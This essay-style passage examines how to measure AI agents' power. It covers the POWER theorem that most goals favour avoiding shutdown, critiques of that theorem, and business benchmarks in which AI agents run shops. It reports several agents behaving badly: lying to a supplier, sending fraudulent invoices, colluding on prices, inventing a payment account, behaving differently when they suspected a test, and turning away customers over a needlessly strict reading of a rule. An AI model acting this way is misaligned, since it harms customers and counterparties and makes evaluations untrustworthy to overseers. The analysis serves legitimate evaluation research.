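The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had argued that capable AI systems would seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Turner and colleagues wanted to test this argument mathematically. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or carry on and settle in state X or state Y. The three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and X or Y has it in the other four. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and X turns every order that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on.

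The general theorem uses the same kind of swap. It requires that exchanging some states turn the smaller set of final outcomes available after one action into part of the larger set available after another. These outcomes must also not overlap with the agent's other possible outcomes. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reshuffling the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This version applies to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited time. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost can reach only one final screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even if they have nothing to do with the game's score.

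Seeking POWER is not always optimal, however. In one of the paper's examples, one route leads to three resting places and has a POWER of 3/4. Another leads more directly to two of them and has a POWER of 2/3. For two-thirds of the random goals, the best resting place is one of those two, so the route with less POWER is usually the better choice.

The theorem is also a count of reward functions, and developers do not choose those at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument that power-seeking AI would cause a catastrophe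 must show that agents would want power enough to disempower humanity for it, and the theorem does not show this. Turner later warned against treating rewards as an AI's goals, because training with rewards changes how a model works inside but need not make reward its goal.

These objections concern what AI agents will do. POWER could still be a good measure of what they are able to do.

### What POWER shares with resource indices

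POWER avoids some faults of the Composite Index. An option that is never the best for any goal adds nothing to an agent's POWER, whereas every tonne of steel raises a state's score on the Composite Index. POWER also measures what an agent can bring about, which is closer to influence than a list of possessions is.

But POWER averages over goals, whereas a policy-contingency framework starts by specifying what the agent is trying to do. POWER also assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy, and so converts its resources into outcomes perfectly. An unskilled agent and a skilled one with the same access therefore have the same POWER. The formula doesn't represent other people separately either. A bank clerk who approves the agent's payments is part of the environment, just as a door is. If the clerk would become suspicious after the third payment, the model's rules have to include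 that from the start.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that POWER mixes the ability to steer events with the luck of being somewhere good. For example, the agent that is shut down can't change anything, so its power by Dahl's formula is zero, yet its POWER is 0.5. An agent with two options has a POWER of 2/3, but only the 1/6 above 0.5 comes from having a choice.

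### When more access achieves less

Suppose an agent can use one of n tools, and the value of each tool's result is independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that all n values are below some number x is xⁿ. The expected value of the best tool is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

Now suppose the agent finds the best tool with probability s and otherwise picks one at random, which gives 0.5 on average. Its expected result is

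s × n/(n + 1) + (1 − s) × 0.5

| Tools | Perfect chooser | Agent with s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The unskilled agent with nine tools scores 0.58, less than the 0.67 that a perfect chooser scores with two. A measure that assumes perfect choice would rank the unskilled agent higher, at 0.90 to 0.67. With nine tools, an agent needs a success rate of about 0.42 to match the perfect chooser with two, and if its success rate is below one in three, it can't match that score with any number of tools.

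In the table, extra tools always help the unskilled agent a little, because its success rate stays the same. In practice, a longer list may be harder to search. An agent that always picks the better of two tools but finds the best of nine only a fifth of the time would do better with only two.

Turner and colleagues discuss the same problem in an appendix. Some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They describe a world with an astronomical number of actions. Going left leads to two final states that are easy to find. Going right leads to three, but only a single action reaches each of two of them, so an agent exploring at random will almost certainly never discover those. Their remedy is to calculate POWER with the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal. With random rewards between 0 and 1, this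 gives:

| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everything except the two hidden actions | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Everything | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Going right gives an agent more power than the other position does if the agent knows everything, but less if it knows nearly everything. Any ranking of the two positions must therefore specify the agent.

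### Measuring agents by what they do

Calculating POWER with an agent's actual policy requires knowing how the agent would behave for each goal. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated a related quantity, *effective empowerment*, from records of what AI agents did. *Empowerment* is an older measure of how much an agent's actions can affect later states, usually defined as the largest effect that any policy could have. Effective empowerment is how much one can learn about later states from the actions an agent actually takes.

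They tested agents based on two models from 2024 in two simple text games. In one, the agent had to get past boxes to reach a square on a small grid. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it had to move a stack of disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. As they added boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell further below its theoretical maximum and the agents' average rewards fell with it, which the theoretical maximum alone would not have shown.

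An agent that always does the same thing in a given state has zero effective empowerment, even if it always succeeds, because its action adds no information beyond the state itself. The measure therefore needs records of the agent pursuing varied goals. Even a high score doesn't show whether the agent changed the things its user cared about.

### Naming the goals

Two positions may be impossible to rank by how much power they give an agent unless something is known about the agent's goals. Tarsney (2025) proved this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* for agents that maximize expected value. In a version of his example with four possible outcomes, an agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

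| What the agent wants | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three outcomes | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One particular outcome | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The figures are the agent's chances of getting what it wants. An agent that is easy to please prefers the position that lets it rule out the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the position that lets it promote the one good outcome. A measure such as POWER can still rank the two positions by averaging over goals, but the ranking depends on which goals the analyst includes and how much weight the analyst gives each one.

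Some comparisons between positions hold whatever the agent's goals are. If one position lets an agent do everything a second position does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Tarsney uses this to defend part of Bostrom's argument, since survival and free information usually add possibilities without removing any. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney concludes that the argument predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome has little need to compromise. It predicts much less in a world where many actors limit each other's power.

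If an agent has a known task, such as getting refunds from airlines, an analyst can simply replace the average over all goals with the probability of getting a refund, and compare that with the probability if the agent did nothing. The result is Dahl's measure, with its scope (refunds) and domain (airlines) stated. It applies only to refunds, so an analyst worried about misuse has to repeat the calculation for each harmful goal the agent might pursue.

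### Other people's responses

POWER treats everyone else as part of a fixed environment. Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, extended it to games with several players in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). In this version, a player's power is the best result it could expect given the other players' strategies, averaged over its own possible goals.

The children's game matching pennies shows the difference this makes. Ann and Bob each show a coin. Ann wins if the coins match. Otherwise, Bob wins.

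| How they play | Ann's power | Bob's power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann always shows heads, Bob chooses at random | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both choose at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If Ann and Bob both always show heads, Ann wins every time, but Bob could win every time by switching to tails. When Bob starts choosing at random, Ann's power halves, although her coin, her skill and the rules have not changed. Stavrianos proved that in any game where the players divide a fixed total, their powers add up to at least that total. They add up to exactly that total only when every player is responding as well as possible to the others. Two chess beginners may both have the power to win, because either could exploit the other's mistakes with a strong move. As players improve, they leave each other fewer mistakes to exploit.

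By the same reasoning, an AI agent's power over a company's staff depends partly on how predictable and careful they are, so a single training session on fraud could reduce it. However, one agent's power need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the order as long as nobody insists on anything.

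Versions of empowerment have a similar problem when there are several people or agents. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the usual formula does not extend directly to agents that affect one another. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) simulated AI assistants that maximized one person's empowerment, and found that this could significantly reduce another person's influence and rewards, a harm that would be missed by measuring only the person being helped.

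### Measuring the power of the people involved

Some researchers want AI systems to protect human power, so they need a measure of it that allows for people's mistakes. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count roughly how many goals a person can reliably achieve. Their formula is

W = log₂ (sum over goals of V²)

V is the probability that the person would achieve a particular goal if they had it. Squaring V gives more weight to goals the person can achieve reliably. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different possible outcomes, can give each of the four outcomes a probability of one half. The sum of V² is then 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the person's power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

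To estimate V, Heitzig and Potham model a person who acts partly from habit, reasons imperfectly and has fixed beliefs about what others will do. They then calculate the person's chances of reaching a goal, given how the AI and other people would actually behave. Their measure therefore accounts for both conversion and other people's responses, although it still averages over goals.

The formula also applies to the agent with nine tools if each of its possible goals is to use a particular tool. The agent picks the tool it wants with probability 0.2 + 0.8/9, or about 0.29, so its power is log₂ (9 × 0.29²), or about −0.4 bits. An agent that has two tools and always picks the one it wants has a power of 1 bit. The two agents rank in the same order by this measure as by their results.

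*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar formula from a list of principles that a measure of power should satisfy. If this measure uses the same set of outcomes as ordinary empowerment and gives no extra weight to reliability, empowerment can never exceed it for a perfectly rational person. Empowerment ignores mistakes, however, so it can exceed the measure for a person who makes them.

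Oberman measures a person's power by what they can guarantee whatever the AI does, and the AI's power by how far it can move events from the course the person would otherwise have chosen. Suppose someone who would always choose the right road alone follows an AI's directions 30% of the time. The AI can raise the chance of a wrong turn from 0 to 0.3, and this increase of 0.3 is also its power by Dahl's formula. The person can guarantee only a 70% chance of taking the right road, even if the AI has never given bad directions.

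*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, defines disempowerment by outcomes instead. In one of its examples, a user is disempowered because the public comment they submit with an AI's help doesn't reflect their own values, even though they could still write one that does. Oberman's definition is more useful for deciding how much to rely on an AI, and the study's is more useful for finding out what has already happened.

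### The case for assuming perfect play

The best defence of POWER is that, by assuming perfect play, it gives an upper bound that no agent can exceed on average over the same goals in the same environment. This bound is useful because a company may replace the model behind an agent within weeks and leave its passwords and payment limits unchanged. In the example with nine tools, an agent that finds the best tool a fifth of the time scores 0.58. If a new model finds it nine times out of ten, the score rises to 0.86. Someone who granted access based on the first score would have underestimated the risk, but the upper bound of 0.90 would still hold.

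Baldwin's potential power takes the actor's actual skill into account, so it can't exceed this bound. The bound is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding what access to give an agent, but actual performance is a better basis for predicting what the current agent will do with that access. Researchers can measure differences in performance directly by giving several AI agents the same business to run.

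The bound is often too loose to be useful, though. Nine tools give 0.90 and 99 tools give 0.99, so by this measure an agent with moderate access is close to the maximum. Since it bounds an average, it also doesn't limit what an agent can achieve for one particular goal. An agent with a POWER of 0.67 might still be certain to succeed at the task its owner most wants to prevent.

The bound also fails to hold if other people change their behaviour. If an analyst calculated Ann's power while Bob was choosing at random, her limit would be 0.5, but she could exceed it once Bob went back to always showing heads. Similarly, a bound calculated while staff check every payment no longer applies once they trust the agent and stop checking. This can happen in Oberman's model because following an AI's advice makes people more likely to follow it again. A safer bound would assume that staff are as careless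 as they might plausibly become.

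## AI agents given equal money and tools

POWER depends on what an agent has access to and assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of it. Researchers can test what real agents do with the same access by giving several models identical money and tools and letting each run a business. If one model finishes the year with $15,000 and another with nothing, the difference can't come from what they had at the start. Biddle's simulations of 73 Easting similarly kept the American tanks constant and varied how well the Iraqis had prepared.

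### Vending-Bench

In February 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). Each model started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent could search the web, email wholesalers, keep notes and instruct a second program that stocked the machine, set prices and collected cash. Another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from prices, weather, season and the variety on offer. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, counted as cash plus unsold goods at cost price.

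| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One human, one run | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Each model's five runs varied greatly. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked the sales of every product and worked out that weekends were busier. In its shortest, it tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived, announced that the business had closed, and then tried to contact the FBI because it was still being charged the $2 fee. Such collapses don't seem to result from a full memory, since Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when a model's memory filled up and when it collapsed.

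The choice of score also affected which run ranked first. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash, and a different run, by Sonnet, had the highest net worth. In that run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from its own storeroom. Counting the stored goods as wealth is a little like counting Saudi Arabia's stored Abrams tanks as military strength.

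Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores an agent only on its bank balance after a simulated year. By August 2025, the company had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). It used the experience to make the simulation harder. Suppliers may now quote absurd prices, offer one deal and deliver another, or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. An agent that does nothing runs out of money after 250 days.

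In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515 (± $1,074), followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 (± $2,094) and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 (± $1,181). Astra's lead is about twice the largest of these spreads, but the two Claude models are only $245 apart, so their order could easily be due to chance. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000 with the same money and tools, so even Astra made only about a quarter of that. The best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and got low prices by bargaining or changing suppliers.

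The agents start with equal cash but use different amounts of compute. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Sol averaged $14,428, which was $1,087 less than Astra. If the agents had to pay for their own computing, Astra's lead would shrink to $381.

A model's place on this leaderboard may be a poor guide to its skill elsewhere. Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in November 2026 but came 12th on Vending-Bench 2. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable recognized the test and recalled from the original paper that each product had a reference price and a price elasticity. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale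 prices. Fable's suspicions were partly right, because the published description of the test warns of dishonest suppliers. Its score may therefore reflect how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested, and it might do better or worse in a real shop.

An earlier version of Fable did best in a test with far more money. CEO-Bench, which Princeton University published in June 2026, gives an agent a simulated start-up with $1 million, 34 tools and 500 days. 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026) reports that most models ended with less than the original $1 million, while Claude Fable 5 turned it into $47 million in its better run. Fable 5 had only two runs, neither of which ended in bankruptcy. The tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the starting money, but they give good reason to doubt that one ranking of business skill would hold for every business.

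A final balance also shows little about why an agent did well, as *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, points out. Some recent tests therefore trace gains and losses to specific actions.

### Project Vend

Real customers can learn how to trick an agent, unlike simulated ones, which follow a formula. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, named Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Simon Willison's notes on *Project Vend*, Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers through Slack, the company's chat system. People from Andon Labs did the physical work.

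The first report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025), credits Claudius with quickly finding suppliers of unusual products, but concludes that "we would not hire Claudius". When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told some customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It gave discounts to people who asked for them, although nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic, and sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them.

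Claudius controlled the shop's money and prices, but employees had much influence over Claudius. With only words to bargain with, they persuaded it to sell at a loss. Its balance sheet recorded the loss but not who had caused it.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes the second phase, in which the company ran Claudius on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It also gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and records of what each item had cost. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery times before promising anything, and a second AI agent acted as its chief executive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable, although people could still manipulate it.

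Because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the organization together, we can't tell from the profit how much each contributed. Separating the model's effect from the rest would take four shops, one for each combination of the old or new model with the old or new tools and organization. The effects might interact, as those of skill and technology did in Biddle's simulations. For example, cost records help only if the model consults them.

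The available evidence is partial. In Vending-Bench 2, which keeps the tools the same, the average balance rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7, so a better model can be enough to make a simulated business profitable. In the office shop, Anthropic thought the compulsory checks had helped a great deal because they led Claudius to quote higher, more realistic prices. The chief executive was less useful. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and Anthropic suspected that the shop had made money despite the chief executive.

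### New businesses with real customers

In late 2026 Andon Labs let agents choose their own businesses. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the results of 15 companies, five for each of three models. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company began with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a browser, email and web hosting. The agents could not send unsolicited messages or get human help.

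| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130, $311 |

An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have done better than all three models. Astra came first by spending little on advertisements. It also turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery times too strictly. Fable's business selling funeral programmes took in $338, the most of any business, but it also lost the most. Fable's lead over Gemini could be due to chance, because each model ran only five businesses and their losses varied widely. Three days is also a very short time to judge a new company.

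Fable ranks first at getting strangers to buy something. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements made a purchase, compared with around 4% for a typical business run by people. Nobody could have bought from Fable's shops if it hadn't opened them, so its power over whether a visitor bought there was about 0.017 by Dahl's formula. Its power over whether a visitor bought such a product at all was smaller, because some visitors would have bought one elsewhere.

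A profit can also come from fraud. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours, with instructions to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled them all. If a few people had paid, Qwen would have topped the ranking. The agents also used about $2,800 worth of computing and spent $360 on everything else, so cash was a small part of the resources they used.

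### Suppliers and rivals

Money is itself a power resource, so a business test scored by final bank balance measures how well an agent turns some resources into others. The agents' emails are better evidence of influence. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused its request to pay $1.00. Opus then falsely told a competing supplier that it already paid $1.00, and Andon Labs reports that the new supplier matched that price.

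The lie may have gained less than 35 cents a can, because the new supplier might have offered $1.00, or something close to it, anyway. Unlike diplomats, researchers using a simulation could save the run just before the email, replace the email with an honest request, and repeat both versions many times. If the supplier accepted $1.00 in 60% of the runs with the lie and 20% of those without it, the lie's effect on the probability of acceptance would be 0.40. This result would apply only to simulated suppliers, since a real wholesaler might ask to see an invoice.

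In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. The table compares three models' averages from six solo runs with their averages from four games against one another.

| Model | Alone | Against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Competition cut Grok's balance by a quarter and Opus's by an eighth, which put Opus slightly ahead. Four games are too few to be confident about the $164 gap, but the change illustrates why an agent's score against a formula doesn't reliably predict its score against rivals.

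Agents can also influence one another's prices by agreement. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. If its rivals kept their prices up because of the proposal, Sol had influenced them and profited from it. But Claude Opus 5, one of those rivals, proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its arena games, so it may have needed little persuading. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, so a proposal that succeeds with one version of a model may fail with the next.

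### Winning and persuading

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, negotiating in private before they all move at once. Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system, played it at a high level against people in 2022. Alliances are central to the game, so observers could reasonably have assumed that Cicero was good at persuading other players.

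In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues measured persuasion in two dozen games of Diplomacy between people and the AI agent Cicero. They asked players for their intended moves before negotiations began, then compared those plans with what other players asked them to do and what they did. A player who had already planned to attack Austria did not count as persuaded when someone suggested it. This comparison supplies most of the evidence missing from United Nations voting records. But a player could still have changed plans because of a third player's message.

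Cicero won most of the games, but mainly through its moves, and people were still better at persuasion and deception. Its wins were therefore poor evidence of influence through negotiation, even though the game is built on negotiation. The finding no longer shows what AI can do, because current language models are far more capable than Cicero's, but measuring persuasion and deception separately from wins is still just as useful.

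A later Anthropic experiment, *Project Deal*, measured bargaining more directly. Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of employees in four parallel markets. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, employees in two of these markets were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Because assignment was random, better goods or keener owners are unlikely to explain a consistent advantage for one model. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus got $2.68 more per item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, so these differences are more than a tenth of the average price.

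This is good evidence that a more skilled agent can get better terms from the other side. But the agents on that side were also versions of Claude, and might give way more easily than a person reluctant to sell. The 69 participants were colleagues trading small items, and those with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage. If people knew which model they faced, they could refuse to haggle or get a better agent, and much of Opus's advantage might disappear.
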